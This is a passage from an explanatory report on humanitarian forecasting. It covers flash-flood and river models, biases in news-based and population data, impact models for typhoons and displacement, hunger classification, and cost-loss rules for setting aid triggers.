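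Google used these records to train an LSTM that estimates whether a flash flood is likely in each 20-by-20-kilometre square in the next 24 hours. Its inputs are satellite and gauge-based rainfall, global weather forecasts, and fixed attributes such as urban density, terrain and how much water the soil absorbs (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026, *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting*). It does not use weather radar, which American flash-flood warnings depend on and most poorer countries lack. The forecasts cover only areas with more than 100 people per square kilometre, because newspapers report more floods there.

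A 20-kilometre square can contain a whole city, so residents can't use an alert at that scale to find out which streets will flood. The alert may still be enough for a city to put rescue crews on standby.

### The comparison with American warnings

To show how hard flash floods are to forecast, Zlydenko and Cohen converted the US National Weather Service's flash-flood warnings to 20-kilometre squares and 24-hour periods, then scored them by the same method as Google's model. The warnings caught 22% of the listed floods (recall), and 44% of the warnings matched a flood in the records (precision). Zlydenko and Cohen say the model gets similar results in many of the countries that flood most often, but they published maps of scores by country and no overall figure.

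These percentages are a poor measure of how well American warnings work. Converting a warning to a large square and a whole day discards the local detail that makes it useful to someone in a particular valley. Google also calculated recall from the severe floods in GDACS but precision from the news reports in Groundsource, so combining the two into an F1 score would be a mistake. GDACS is not limited to flash floods, so some of the misses may be slow river floods that a flash-flood warning is not meant to cover.

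The comparison supports the claim that a model using only global data can match a well-equipped national service on a coarse test, but it can't show whether the model would match that service in deciding which neighbourhood to evacuate.

### Floods that nobody reported

When training data rely on newspaper reports, an unreported flood appears as a storm with no flood. Suppose a certain kind of storm floods a capital city and a provincial town equally often, 40% of the time, but newspapers report 90% of the floods in the capital and only 10% of those in the town. The training data will then show floods after 36% of these storms in the capital and 4% in the town. If the model can use density and terrain to tell the two places apart, it will learn those rates, and an alert threshold of 20% will produce alerts for the capital but none for the town.

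Unreported floods also distort the scores. Suppose a better model issues ten alerts for the town over several years, the town floods ten times, and six of the alerts precede a flood. The model's true precision and recall are both 60%. If newspapers covered only one of the ten floods, its measured precision would be at most 10%, and its measured recall would be either zero or 100%.

Scoring against news reports therefore favours a model that has learned which floods newspapers tend to report. This scoring counts correct forecasts of the nine floods missing from the record as false alarms, and it barely penalises a model that misses those floods because it issues no alerts for the town.

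Google's researchers checked 100 alerts per continent by hand and found that many apparent false alarms were real floods, so the model's precision is higher than measured. But checking alerts can't find floods that had no alert. It also requires evidence that a flood happened, which is least likely to exist in the places with the fewest reporters.

In a conference abstract, *Groundsource*, the same group (Zlydenko, Mayo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data are biased towards recent years, populated places and places with more news coverage. *Dissecting Groundsource* (rdjarbeng, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the released file, gives an idea of the size of these biases. Africa has 4.2% of the records but about 17% of the world's people, while Europe has 22% of the records. About 65% of the records date from 2020 or later and only 1.5% from before 2010, so the rising number of records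 is not evidence that floods have become more common. The file also doesn't link records to the articles behind them, so outsiders can't check a particular flood.

The flash-flood model's accuracy is still unknown for much of Africa. Zlydenko and Cohen left out countries with fewer than ten floods in the reference data, because scores based on so few events would be unreliable. Even with ten floods, a model that detects five could plausibly have a true recall anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

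rdjarbeng applied a similar method to the World Health Organization's outbreak reports, and about half of the resulting records were in Africa. Groundsource therefore has few African floods at least partly because it relies on online news. Transcripts of local radio, reports from residents and radar images could add floods that newspapers missed.

Deaths from heat are even easier to miss than floods. A death certificate may list heart failure as the cause without mentioning the weather, so researchers usually estimate heat deaths by comparing total deaths with the number expected. If a city normally has 100 deaths a day and has 130 a day during a five-day heatwave, the estimate is 150 extra deaths, even if doctors attributed only ten to heat. This method needs a register that records nearly every death. Without one, a heatwave can kill many people without appearing in a disaster database,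 and forecasters can't learn the temperature at which deaths there start to rise.

### People mapped in the wrong place

Forecasters estimate how many people a flood will reach by laying a map of the water over a map of the population. Google's figure of 700 million people covered by its river forecasts at the end of 2024 comes from this calculation, using population data from WorldPop, a research group at the University of Southampton. Errors in the population map therefore cause errors in the number of people reported as covered or at risk.

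Most such maps divide census totals for whole districts among small squares, usually based on the buildings, roads or lights visible in satellite images. Suppose a district has 8,000 people in a town and 2,000 in hamlets along a river. The satellite detects every building in the town but only a quarter of those in the hamlets. A map that divides people by visible buildings will give the hamlets about 590 people instead of 2,000 and add the other 1,410 to the town, although the district total will still be correct.

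Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, tested these maps without using a census. When a dam floods a valley, the authorities usually count the people they have to move. The researchers compared those counts at 307 dam sites in 35 countries with the populations five global maps showed for the same areas. All five maps were too low, by between 53% (WorldPop) and 84% (GHS-POP, a European map).

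Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026) point out in *Billions uncounted?* that, taken literally, this would mean censuses had missed between 1 and 2.6 billion rural people. They consider the test too weak for such a conclusion. Some families leave long before a dam is finished, so a map may correctly show an empty valley while the official count still includes them. One German site had only about 13 residents, so an error of five or six people is a large percentage. About two-thirds of the sites are in China, and leaving them out increases WorldPop's shortfall from 53% to 71% but reduces another map's from 67% to 12%.

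The makers of the maps raise another objection in WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation*. The maps often treat lakes and reservoirs as permanent, so a map for a year before the dam existed may show water, and no people, where a village then stood. When the map makers extended the comparison five kilometres beyond each reservoir, most of the differences disappeared. In November 2026 the original researchers added a note to Aalto University's *Significant proportion of world's rural population missing from global estimates, says study*, saying that people mapped in the wrong place may still have been counted.

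Both sides now accept that many of these people may be misplaced rather than uncounted. That largely answers the question about the world's total population, but flood forecasts depend on where people live. A map that misplaces people by five kilometres can move them from a riverbank to a hillside and show a flood reaching nobody. Koebe and colleagues object that dam sites are unrepresentative because they lie in steep valleys next to water, but places next to water matter most for flood forecasting.

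The size of the error today is much less certain. The test data end in 2010, and satellite maps of buildings have improved since then. WorldPop's shortfall fell from about 80% for 2000 to 32% for 2010. The mistake over reservoirs also shouldn't affect an ordinary flood plain. The 53% figure therefore shouldn't be used to correct a present-day estimate of people at risk.

Other tests also show that population maps put people in the wrong places. *Scaling and Population Loss in Mexican Urban Centres* (2025) compared GHS-POP with detailed census counts in 69 Mexican metropolitan areas. The map showed too many people in city centres and too few on the outskirts. *How accurate are WorldPop-Global-Unconstrained gridded population data at the cell-level?* used a simulated population for part of Namibia, so the researchers knew exactly where everyone lived. The map's accuracy differed enormously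 between urban and rural areas, and outdated census figures explained little of the error. This suggests a new census alone would not fix the maps, although the study tested only one map in one region.

How much these errors matter depends on the decision. Nigerian planners have used WorldPop's map to estimate how many people in each state were exposed to a flood. States are large, so many of the people the map misplaces are still counted in the right one. The errors matter more to an agency choosing which villages should receive cash, because the map can put people in the wrong village. The agency also needs a register of names and a way to pay people, and a family missing from the register gets nothing even if the map is perfect.

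### A village with no gauge, no newspaper and no census entry

Google's river model can use global data to produce a seven-day forecast for a riverside village where nobody measures the flow, no newspaper sends a reporter and the last census missed every household. The forecast may appear on Flood Hub as a virtual gauge. The flash-flood model covers only places that a population map shows as fairly densely populated, so it probably leaves the village out.

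If the river floods without an alert, no database records the miss. If an alert comes before a flood that the news doesn't report, a test based on news reports counts the alert as a false alarm. An impact-based forecast may show the water in the right place and still estimate that nobody will be affected. The forecasts cover the village, but nobody knows how accurate they are, and years of further forecasts won't change that unless someone records what the river did.

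That record could begin cheaply, with a painted scale on a bridge post and a volunteer who reads it every day. An agency could also call the village after each alert, and after each heavy storm that didn't trigger one, to ask whether it flooded. A few years of readings might be enough to start fine-tuning a model. They would provide much less information about rare floods, because a village starting records today can expect only about one 10-year flood by the end of 2036.

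## From forecasting the hazard to forecasting who will be harmed

An aid agency that receives a river forecast still has to work out how many people will need food or shelter. An impact-based forecast estimates this by combining a flood or storm forecast with data on the people and buildings in the hazard's path. A risk map also estimates harm, but as an average over many years rather than for a particular event.

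| Product | Example for one village |
|---|---|
| Hazard forecast | One metre of water on Thursday |
| Impact-based forecast | About 60 houses destroyed on Thursday |
| Risk map | An average of three houses destroyed each year |

A government can use the risk map to choose where to build an embankment, but it needs a forecast to decide whether to send boats this week.

### The same flood in two villages

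Suppose two villages each have a 50% chance of a flood one metre deep on Thursday. Each has 200 houses, all in the flood's path. One village has brick houses worth $8,000 each, which lose 10% of their value in a metre of water. The other has mud houses worth $1,000 each, which lose 60%. Multiplying hazard, exposure and vulnerability gives the expected damage:

Brick village: 0.5 × (200 × $8,000) × 0.10 = $80,000

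Mud village: 0.5 × (200 × $1,000) × 0.60 = $60,000

The brick village stands to lose more money. But suppose each of its families has $1,000 in savings, while each family in the mud village has $50. If the flood comes, each brick house will need $800 of repairs, which its owners can pay for. Each mud house will need $600, which leaves its owners $550 short. The mud village as a whole would be $110,000 short.

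An agency that ranked the villages by expected damage would therefore help the wrong one first. Few models predict anything as useful as how much money a family will lack. They need past records to learn from, so they usually predict harms that people already count, such as destroyed houses or people forced from their homes.

### From river flow to people leaving home

Researchers at the Swiss university ETH Zürich built a model that estimates how many people a river flood will displace. Riedel, Röösli and colleagues (2024), in *Fluvial Flood Inundation and Socio-Economic Impact Model Based on Open Data*, describe five steps:

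1. Take the river flow that GloFAS forecasts for each square of a map.
2. Convert the flow into a return period.
3. Use the return period to look up the flood depth on existing flood maps.
4. Lay the flood over WorldPop's population map.
5. Assume that a fixed share of residents leave home wherever the water exceeds a fixed depth.

For step 2, the researchers fitted a curve to the highest flow of each year in 36 years of GloFAS simulations. If the curve gives a 95% chance that a year's highest flow stays below the forecast flow, that flow has a return period of 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20 years. Because the forecast and the curve come from the same model, a steady bias in GloFAS cancels out.

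The flood maps exist only for certain return periods, so the model interpolates between them. If the water at one spot is 0.4 metres deep in a 20-year flood and 1.0 metre in a 50-year flood, the model estimates 0.7 metres for a 35-year flood, which is halfway between the two. In a typical version of the model, 22% of residents leave once the water is deeper than 0.58 metres. If 1,000 people live there, the model counts about 220 as displaced.

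Riedel and colleagues chose the depth and the share to fit official reports from Sindh, a province of Pakistan where floods displaced about 7.3 million people in 2022. The model applies the same two numbers everywhere, so it would predict the same displacement in the brick village as in the mud one.

The model was poor at showing where the water went. Within the area that a 500-year flood could reach, it showed flooding on 57% of the land that satellites recorded as under water in August 2022 and on 58% of the land they recorded as dry, about what chance would produce. Adding a global database of flood defences changed the figures to 41% and 35%, only slightly better than chance. Satellite records of floods have errors too, but those errors are unlikely to explain such a weak match.

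The model can give a reasonable total for a whole province because the researchers adjusted it to reported displacement. For most large floods in Pakistan since 2010, its national estimates had the right order of magnitude. Its estimates for single districts were less reliable. It predicted too many displaced people in cities such as Karachi and too few in rural districts such as Umerkot, where people may have left homes that had not flooded because they had lost their crops or food supply.

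Riedel and colleagues also applied the model to a forecast from 8 July 2023, shortly before floods in Pakistan. It predicted that an average of 255,211 people would be displaced if there were no flood defences, and 77,959 with the defences listed in the database. They suggest treating these figures as the worst and best cases. An agency deciding how many tents to buy would therefore face a threefold difference due to uncertainty about flood defences rather than the weather.

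ETH Zürich is now testing this approach for Ethiopia, Nigeria and Uganda with OCHA and 510, the data team of the Netherlands Red Cross. The partners want to add estimates of affected people to the river-flow thresholds that now trigger aid. *River Flood Impact Forecasting to Support Humanitarian Anticipatory Action* (Kobler, McCaughey and colleagues, 2026) reports early tests on past floods, in which the model overestimated the harm from some floods and underestimated it from others, with no consistent bias. The ranking of floods by severity again depended heavily on the data about defences. This is a serious problem because a trigger has to separate the worst floods from the rest.

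GloFAS has its own maps of likely flooding and the effects on people, schools and hospitals. ECMWF's *Flood Risk Products* labels them experimental, and the flood map does not account for any defences.

### Predicting which houses a typhoon will destroy

Aid agencies already use an impact model for typhoons in the Philippines. The group 510 began developing it with the Philippine and German Red Cross in 2016. The Philippine Red Cross adopted it in 2019 to decide when to act before a typhoon, and OCHA adopted it in 2021. According to Anticipation Hub's *Impact based forecasting for typhoons in the Philippines*, the Red Cross acts when a typhoon is very likely to destroy more than 10% of the buildings in a municipality. Its plan covers 19 provinces on the eastern coast.

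The model learned from 39 typhoons between 2006 and 2020. For each municipality, the training data combine the storm's wind, rain and distance with fixed facts such as slope, coastline, poverty and the materials of walls and roofs. The model predicts the percentage of houses the storm will destroy.

It uses XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each correcting part of the error that the earlier ones left. The first tree might sort municipalities by wind speed and predict 12% damage for those with the strongest winds. If places with flimsy walls actually lost 20%, a later tree can add a few percentage points for flimsy walls.

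Kooshki Forooshani, van den Homberg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a global impact-based forecasting model for tropical cyclones*, rebuilt this model and tested it on each typhoon after training it on the others. In 447 cases, a municipality lost more than 10% of its houses. The model predicted 254 of these cases (57% recall), and 173 of its 427 alerts were false alarms. A newer version predicted 295 cases and raised 169 false alarms. The journal has attached a correction to the paper, so these counts should be read with some caution.

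The newer version uses only data available worldwide and predicts damage for small map squares instead of whole municipalities. It still predicts the worst damage poorly. In a test on 12 recent typhoons, its typical error was about 34 percentage points where more than half the houses were destroyed.

The tests also used the observed track and strength of each storm, which forecasters don't have in advance. The Philippine Red Cross needs 72 hours to carry out measures such as handing out house-strengthening kits. ECMWF's forecasts of a storm's position three days ahead were wrong by 150–200 km on average. Google's cyclone model, with an error of around 100 km, might improve on that. But 28% of the cyclones that struck the Philippines between 1951 and 2020 strengthened rapidly, and Kooshki Forooshani and colleagues warn that forecasts of such storms may not reach the threshold 72 hours ahead.

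This had already happened by the time of a 2022 review for OCHA. In 2019 the model reached its trigger for Typhoon Phanfone only 12 hours before landfall, too late to plan any action. In 2020 it predicted extreme damage from Typhoon Goni only a few hours before the storm arrived, according to the Netherlands Red Cross's *Model Report* (2022). The reviewers recommended a plan for what staff should do when the model misses a storm.

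The model uses global inputs, but training also requires counts of houses destroyed in past storms, which makes it harder to use in other countries. The Red Crescent in Bangladesh and the Red Cross in Mozambique use simpler rules that combine a wind forecast with data on vulnerability. These rules miss some of what XGBoost can learn, but local staff can see why an alert went out.

### Hunger without a drought

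Rainfall predicts hunger much less well than it predicts floods. Suppose a family earns $60 a month and spends $40 on food. If fighting closes the road to market and food prices double, the same food costs $80, and the family goes hungry even after a good harvest. UNHCR's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen* reports that in 2025 the international system for classifying hunger identified famine in Gaza and parts of Sudan, both of which were war zones.

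That system is the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, or IPC. It sorts people and areas into five phases:

1. minimal hunger
2. stressed
3. crisis
4. emergency
5. catastrophe or famine

People in phase 3 can barely get enough food, or can get it only by selling things they need to earn a living. An area enters phase 3 when at least 20% of its people are in phase 3 or worse. Donors then treat the need for help as urgent.

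In each country, a working group of analysts from UN agencies, charities and local institutions meets two to four times a year. They start with household surveys, which measure hunger in several ways, such as what people ate or whether they skipped meals. These measures often give different results. One might put 15% of an area's people in phase 3 or worse, while another puts 35%. The analysts also consider prices, fighting and weather, then agree in private on a phase and a number of people. Their figures guide about $6 billion of aid a year.

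The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) uses the same five phases but has its own analysts. The US government funds the network, which was set up after the Ethiopian famine of the mid-1980s. Its analysts use crop reports, market prices and satellite images to project hunger six to nine months ahead, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026). In 2024 American officials used FEWS NET data to choose where to drop food in Sudan's Nuba Mountains.

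Such projections can be tested against the phases that analysts later assign. As with flood alerts, the share of correct projections can mislead, because a forecast of no change scores well when few districts get worse. Recall for the districts that got worse is a better test. But the analysts' phases are also judgements, sometimes made by the same organisation that made the projection.

### Estimating hunger with machine learning

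The World Food Programme publishes hunger estimates on its HungerMap. Where it has no recent survey, a machine-learning model estimates hunger from data such as food prices, rainfall, vegetation and conflict deaths, using patterns learned from places and times with surveys. In 2022 Giulia Martini and colleagues reported in *Nature Food* that such models explained up to 81% of the variation in how many people ate too little.

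These are nowcasts, which estimate current conditions rather than predict future crises. Much of the variation may also be between places where people are nearly always hungry and places where they seldom are. A model could predict those lasting differences well and still miss a sudden deterioration, much as a river model can score well by predicting seasonal changes in flow.

News reports may help with sudden changes, because they can mention a closed road or a failed harvest months before a survey team arrives. Ananth Balashankar, Lakshminarayanan Subramanian and Samuel Fraiberger tested this in *Predicting food crises using news streams* (2023), using software to find mentions of likely causes of hunger in 11.2 million articles. Across 21 countries from 2009 to 2020, adding these mentions improved district-level predictions up to 12 months ahead. The gain may be smaller in places with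 few reporters, a problem that also affects flood records taken from newspapers.

All these models learn from surveys or expert classifications, so they also learn any errors in them.

### Official figures probably miss many hungry people

In *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*, Michelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence that the IPC's working groups underestimate hunger. Yet their interviews with more than 20 aid officials and analysts indicated that many donors suspect the groups of exaggerating it to attract money.

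The first test used nearly 10,000 area assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023. It found that 46% more areas than expected had about 15% of their people in phase 3 or worse, and fewer than expected had 25% or 30%. If working groups were inflating their figures, many areas should have been just above the 20% line.

The researchers then averaged the different measures of hunger in 1,849 assessments for which they had the underlying survey results. By these averages, 293.1 million people were in phase 3 or worse, while the working groups had counted 226.9 million. The difference, 66.2 million, is more than a fifth of the higher total. Only about 6.5% of it came from areas near the 20% line, so most of the undercounting has some other cause.

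The figure of 66.2 million overstates the number of separate people, because some populations are counted again in each round of assessments. The ratio of one in five is more useful.

The finding of undercounting also assumes that the plain average is a better estimate than the analysts' figure, and nobody has a true count to check either against. Analysts may have good reasons to discount one measure in a particular country. For example, eating wild plants is a sign of distress in some places and normal in others. The researchers still found undercounting when they repeated the calculation without each measure in turn, so no single misleading measure explains the gap.

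The working groups' estimates fell further below the average when the measures disagreed more. Michelson and colleagues suggest that analysts may choose low numbers when they are unsure, to avoid being accused of raising false alarms. A machine-learning model trained on those classifications would learn to produce low estimates in the same situations.

### The interruption of FEWS NET

In January 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid and ordered work on FEWS NET to stop, and the system went offline (Emanuel (2025), in *U.S. famine warning system comes back, but questions loom*). The suspension lasted about six months. Restarting was slow, partly because the main contractor, Chemonics, had laid off more than 60% of its American staff while waiting for at least $100 million in government payments, according to Devex's *Will the world’s next famine go unseen?*

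FEWS NET is running again under the State Department, but its coverage has gaps. In August 2026 its website had no recent update for Somalia, where about 6.5 million people faced acute hunger. Its August outlook also left out Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen, three countries where the United States had cut aid. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior American aid official, told NPR that the administration did not want its own system to document the damage. The State Department said that coverage had always varied with need, policy priorities, access and cost. On 31 August it promised to resume reporting on all three countries in September. FEWS NET had not reported on Gaza since autumn 2025.

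The IPC does not depend directly on American money, but many of the charities that supply its survey data did. According to Farming Portal's *Global food security monitoring goes dark*, 18 of the 65 countries and territories in the 2026 edition of the main global report on food crises had no usable data on acute hunger. Restrictions on collecting data were another cause. Gaps like these can make global hunger appear to fall. If a country with 5 million hungry people drops out of the data, the reported total falls by 5 million even if just as many people are hungry.

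### Forecasting displacement

The Danish Refugee Council, a charity, forecasts how many people will be living away from their homes because of war, persecution or disaster. Its Foresight model, built with IBM, uses 148 indicators, including measures of violence, the economy and food supply, to predict each country's total one to three years ahead.

The Danish Refugee Council's *Future Displacement Forecasts* (2023) reports that the council's first 188 forecasts had an average error of 19%, and that half had an error below 10%. About 60% of the forecasts were too low. These errors are for the total number of displaced people, which usually changes slowly. If a country's total rises from 1 million to 1.2 million, a forecast of no change has an error of only 17%, although it is 200,000 people too low.

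*An Explainable Forecasting System for Humanitarian Needs Assessment* (Nair, Madsen and Kjærum, 2023) found that repeating the current total was very competitive in countries with long crises, such as Afghanistan. Foresight did better than experts' planning figures in 9 of 13 countries. But it would have missed the flight of close to a million Rohingya from Myanmar in 2017, and it did not predict the war in Ukraine, two of the cases in which agencies most need a warning.

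In March 2025 the charity expected the number of displaced people to rise by 4.2 million that year, from 122.6 million, as Dawn reported. The figure published in June 2026 was 117.8 million (Egeland, 2026, *117.8 million people displaced*). The forecast total was only about 8% too high, but the number had fallen instead of rising. Part of the reason is that many people went home. IDMC's *Global Report on Internal Displacement 2026* (2026) attributes a fall in displacement within countries largely to returns in Sudan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Syria.

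### When aid makes a correct forecast look wrong

Unlike a rain forecast, a hunger forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose analysts correctly predict that 30% of a district will be in phase 3 without help, but donors send food and only 10% end up there. The forecast would then look like a false alarm. Hope Michelson says in University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Global measures consistently underestimate food insecurity* that correct assessments of coming hunger are "in a sense always wrong" for this reason.

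The same record would result if the forecast had been too high and the food had made no difference, so an agency can't claim every failed forecast as evidence that its aid worked.

Past aid can also mislead a machine-learning model. Suppose a district has had ten severe droughts. Aid arrived in eight of them and kept the share of people in phase 3 to 10%, while in the other two it reached 30%. A model that has no data on aid will learn the average:

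0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%

This is below the 20% line, so the model will predict no crisis in the next drought. If donors trust it and send nothing, 30% of the district will go hungry.

Adding aid to the model's inputs would help, but the records are poor. Michelson and colleagues wanted to check whether expected aid explained the low official figures, but they had enough data for only one country, Afghanistan, and the result was too weak to settle the question. Aid data can also distort a model's predictions. Agencies send the most food to the hungriest places, so a simple model may learn to predict more hunger when more food arrives.

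Forecasters can publish two figures, one with planned aid and one without it. FEWS NET's *Food Assistance Outlook Brief* (2026) gives each country's worst expected phase after counting planned and likely food deliveries. A donor who reads a mild phase as a reason to cut aid would remove the deliveries the forecast assumed. In Somalia, American money once helped the World Food Programme feed about 2 million people a month. The programme now feeds 350,000, on half rations. Any forecast that assumed the earlier deliveries would have greatly underestimated hunger.

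The problem is smaller for some kinds of harm. An evacuation saves lives but does not change how many houses a typhoon destroys, so researchers can still score the Philippine model after people have fled. Kits that strengthen houses would affect the score, but only where families received and used them. A successful warning can raise the number of people counted as displaced, because official counts include those who evacuate. If a warning empties a riverside village before a flood, the residents are added to the count even if they all survive.

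## Triggers: deciding in advance when to act on a forecast

A trigger is a rule, set before the season starts, that fixes which forecast will release which money and supplies. Without one, an aid agency can have a good forecast of a flood, and even of the homes it will destroy, and still not know whether to spend money in response. If the chance of a flood is 30%, for example, someone can always argue for waiting another day.

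### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger specifies a forecast source, a hazard threshold, a probability of crossing it, a lead time and an area. For example, a trigger could be to help a district's riverside villages if GloFAS gives at least a 50% chance of a 10-year flood there within seven days.

Real triggers vary widely. The Red Cross and Red Crescent write theirs into early action protocols, which their international federation, IFRC, approves and funds. The table compares the flood triggers in IFRC's *EAP Activation Notification Zambia* (2023) and Anticipation Hub's *Acting in anticipation of severe floods in Mali* with the cyclone trigger in WFP's *Anticipatory Action Activation Mozambique*.

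| | Zambia, river floods | Mali, river floods | Mozambique, cyclones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | GloFAS | River levels measured upstream | Cyclone forecasts |
| Threshold | A 20-year flood affecting over 1,000 households | 633 cm on the Bani River at Sofara | Winds of 119 km/h |
| Lead time | 7 days | Up to 4 days | 96 to 6 hours before landfall |
| Example of use | January 2023 | September 2022 | February 2026, Cyclone Gezani |

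Mali's trigger needs no probability, because it uses a measurement. The river at Sofara is either above 633 cm or it isn't.

Most plans also have a readiness stage, when staff prepare things that would take too long once a flood is on its way, and an activation stage, when they hand out the help. In a plan by the German charity Welthungerhilfe (2025) for a group of villages in Nigeria's Adamawa State, staff use the readiness stage to agree contracts for cash payments and water-treatment supplies. The Zambian protocol, summarised in IFRC's *Zambia*, splits its money between the two stages, with 61,280 Swiss francs provided at once for readiness and stocks, and 98,161 francs that IFRC releases automatically when the trigger fires.

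A plan also needs a rule for stopping. If the chance of a flood drops from 60% to 10% while the trucks are on the road, staff might call off an evacuation but still hand out mosquito nets, which will be useful even without a flood.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that helping a family before a flood costs C, and that if the flood comes, the help prevents a loss of L. If p is the chance of a flood, an agency that does nothing can expect the family to lose pL that help would have saved. Acting costs C whether or not the flood comes. Acting is therefore worthwhile when pL is greater than C, or

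p > C / L.

If help costs $50 and prevents $200 of losses (L), the break-even chance is 50/200, or 25%. L includes only the losses that the help prevents. If a flood destroys a family's $2,000 house and the $50 lets them save only their goats and seed, L is the value of the goats and seed.

The average net value of acting on an alert is pL − C, where p is the precision of the alerts. Version 1 of Google's river model had a precision of 32% for 10-year floods under Google's own scoring rule and 7% under the strict one:

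At 32%: 0.32 × $200 − $50 = +$14

At 7%: 0.07 × $200 − $50 = −$36

The forecasts are the same in both cases, so whether this family should get help depends on how the forecasts are scored. Which figure is better depends on the type of help. A mosquito net works just as well if the flood comes two days later than forecast, so the lenient figure is closer to the truth for nets. But evacuating for one night doesn't help a family if the flood comes two days late. Both figures come from nowcasts, so acting on forecasts made days ahead would be worth less.

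An agency that uses a forecast's stated probability as p must check that probability against past floods. If floods followed only 20% of the forecasts that gave a 40% chance, the agency should use 20%.

### Different thresholds for different kinds of help

A cheap action can justify a lower threshold than an expensive one. In the river example from the beginning, raising the threshold cut the alerts from 20 to 8 and the floods caught from 6 to 4. Suppose the agency can choose between two kinds of help that each save a family $200 in a flood but cost different amounts. The table shows the total net value per family.

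| | 20 alerts, 6 floods caught | 8 alerts, 4 floods caught |
|---|---|---|
| Help costing $50 | $200 | $400 |
| Help costing $10 | $1,000 | $720 |

Lowering the threshold adds 12 alerts and catches 2 more floods, so 17% of the extra alerts are correct. That is above the 5% break-even for the $10 help but below the 25% break-even for the $50 help, so the extra alerts lose money if the agency provides the $50 help. An agency that checks only the average precision across all alerts would miss this loss, because that average is 30%, which is above the break-even.

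*Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action* applied this approach to a Red Cross pilot in Uganda. For each action, the researchers considered how willing the agency was to act "in vain" and how long the action would last. If chlorine for drinking water keeps for a month, supplying it counts as a success even if the flood comes three weeks after the alert, whereas an evacuation would count as a failure.

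### When cash helps even without a flood

The simple rule treats money spent before a flood that never comes as wasted. Cash for a poor family isn't wasted, because the family can buy food or pay school fees with it. If the help is worth S to the family when no flood comes, the net value becomes

pL + (1 − p)S − C

and the break-even chance falls to (C − S) / (L − S).

Suppose the $50 pays for a $40 transfer and $10 of delivery costs, and the transfer is worth $40 to the family in a dry year. The break-even chance is then 10/160, or about 6%. Acting on the 32% alert gains $41.20. Acting on the poor forecast's 7% alert gains $1.20 instead of losing $36, so that forecast is now just good enough to use.

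This argument leaves out what else an agency with a limited fund could do with the money. If S equals C, the break-even chance is zero, and the agency could hand out cash without looking at a forecast. But the $50 that brings $51.20 of benefit after a 7% alert would bring $91.20 if the agency kept it for a 32% alert. False alarms can still do harm even when every family is glad of the cash, because the agency may run out of money before the real flood.

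S is negative for some kinds of help. If a needless evacuation costs a family $30 in lost wages, the break-even chance in the example rises to 80/230, or 35%. The $200 is also an assumption. Trials such as WFP's can test how much loss cash prevents.

### Acting early on a worse forecast

Forecasts get less accurate as lead time grows, but an agency with more time can do more. *Assessing time, cost and quality trade-offs in forecast-based action for floods* describes the choice as one between acting on a poor forecast and settling for less effective action. Suppose a flood has a 30% chance a week ahead, when $50 of help would prevent $200 of losses if the flood came. Two days ahead, the chance is 60%, but with less time the same $50 would prevent only $80 of losses. Acting early has an expected net value of $10, compared with −$2 for waiting for the better forecast.

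An agency can also vary the threshold with lead time. *A decision-led evaluation approach for flood forecasting system developments* tested this with GloFAS on the Brahmaputra and Ganges rivers in Bangladesh for 1999 to 2018. Thresholds that varied with lead time reduced the share of false alarms but also caught fewer floods, so whether they help depends on the costs and losses described above.

The same study compared two versions of GloFAS. The older one was better on the Brahmaputra, especially for small and medium floods, while the newer one caught more such floods on the Ganges. If an agency sets a trigger using one version and the forecaster then upgrades the model, the trigger may be untested on the new version. Version 2 of Google's model, whose flows vary less than version 1's, could cause the same problem for a trigger with a fixed flow threshold.

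### Basis risk in districts and villages

Basis risk, a term from insurance, is the risk that a trigger fires where people are not harmed or fails to fire where they are. It can come from bad forecasts or from a trigger that measures something other than the harm. For example, the flow at one gauge may be a poor indicator of harm in a village on a side stream. The size of the area a trigger covers also affects basis risk.

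Suppose a district has ten villages of equal size, and a flood usually reaches three of them. A district alert is followed by a flood 60% of the time. If the agency helps all ten villages after each alert, the chance that a family it helps will be flooded is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. The agency could instead wait for a separate alert for each village. Village alerts are harder to get right, so suppose 40% are correct and they catch only half of the flooded villages. A third option is to use the district alert but help only four villages that are known to flood first, each of which has a 60% chance of flooding when the district floods.

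| Who gets help | Chance that a family helped is flooded | Net value per family helped | Flooded villages reached, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten villages, after a district alert | 18% | −$14 | 3 |
| Villages with their own alert | 40% | +$30 | 1.5 |
| Four listed villages, after a district alert | 36% | +$22 | 2.4 |

The last column assumes that the district alert came before the flood. On these figures, the list is nearly as well targeted as the village alerts and reaches more of the flooded villages. Making the list requires only a record of which places flood first, which residents can usually supply, and not a better model.

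A trigger can work and still leave out many of the places that flood, as happened in Nigeria. A joint plan by the government and aid agencies covers floods on the Benue River in Adamawa State and uses forecasts from both GloFAS and Google's Flood Hub, according to Anticipation Hub (2025). WFP reports that in September 2025 GloFAS forecast a flow of at least 3,132 cubic metres per second at Wuroboki within five days, and this released $7 million under the plan. Agencies acted in four local government areas, but by WFP's count floods affected 112 across the region. Most of those were outside the plan, so nobody had set a threshold for them.

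### Mali: testing a river gauge against two global models

The Mali Red Cross bases its trigger on how long water takes to travel down the river. When the national hydraulics directorate measures a high level upstream, the protocol predicts that a flood will reach places downstream after the usual travel time. The method is easy to explain, and the water it warns of is already in the river. But it ignores rain that has yet to fall, so it gives at most four days' warning.

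Kuipers, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the riverine flood forecast skill of GloFAS and Google Flood Hub*, tested whether global models could give the Red Cross more time. They used past forecasts for the Niger and Senegal basins to work out when each system would have triggered action in each district, then calculated the probability of detection and the false alarm ratio at several lead times and flood thresholds. The project's code, in the Netherlands Red Cross's *Analysis and comparison of GloFAS and Google FloodHub river discharge data* (2024), counts continuous flooding in one area as a single event, so a two-week flood doesn't count as fourteen successes.

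The researchers checked the triggers against river flow measured by Mali's gauges and against a list of damaging floods. They compiled the list from OCHA, international disaster databases, Malian civil protection records and newspaper articles found by a search program.

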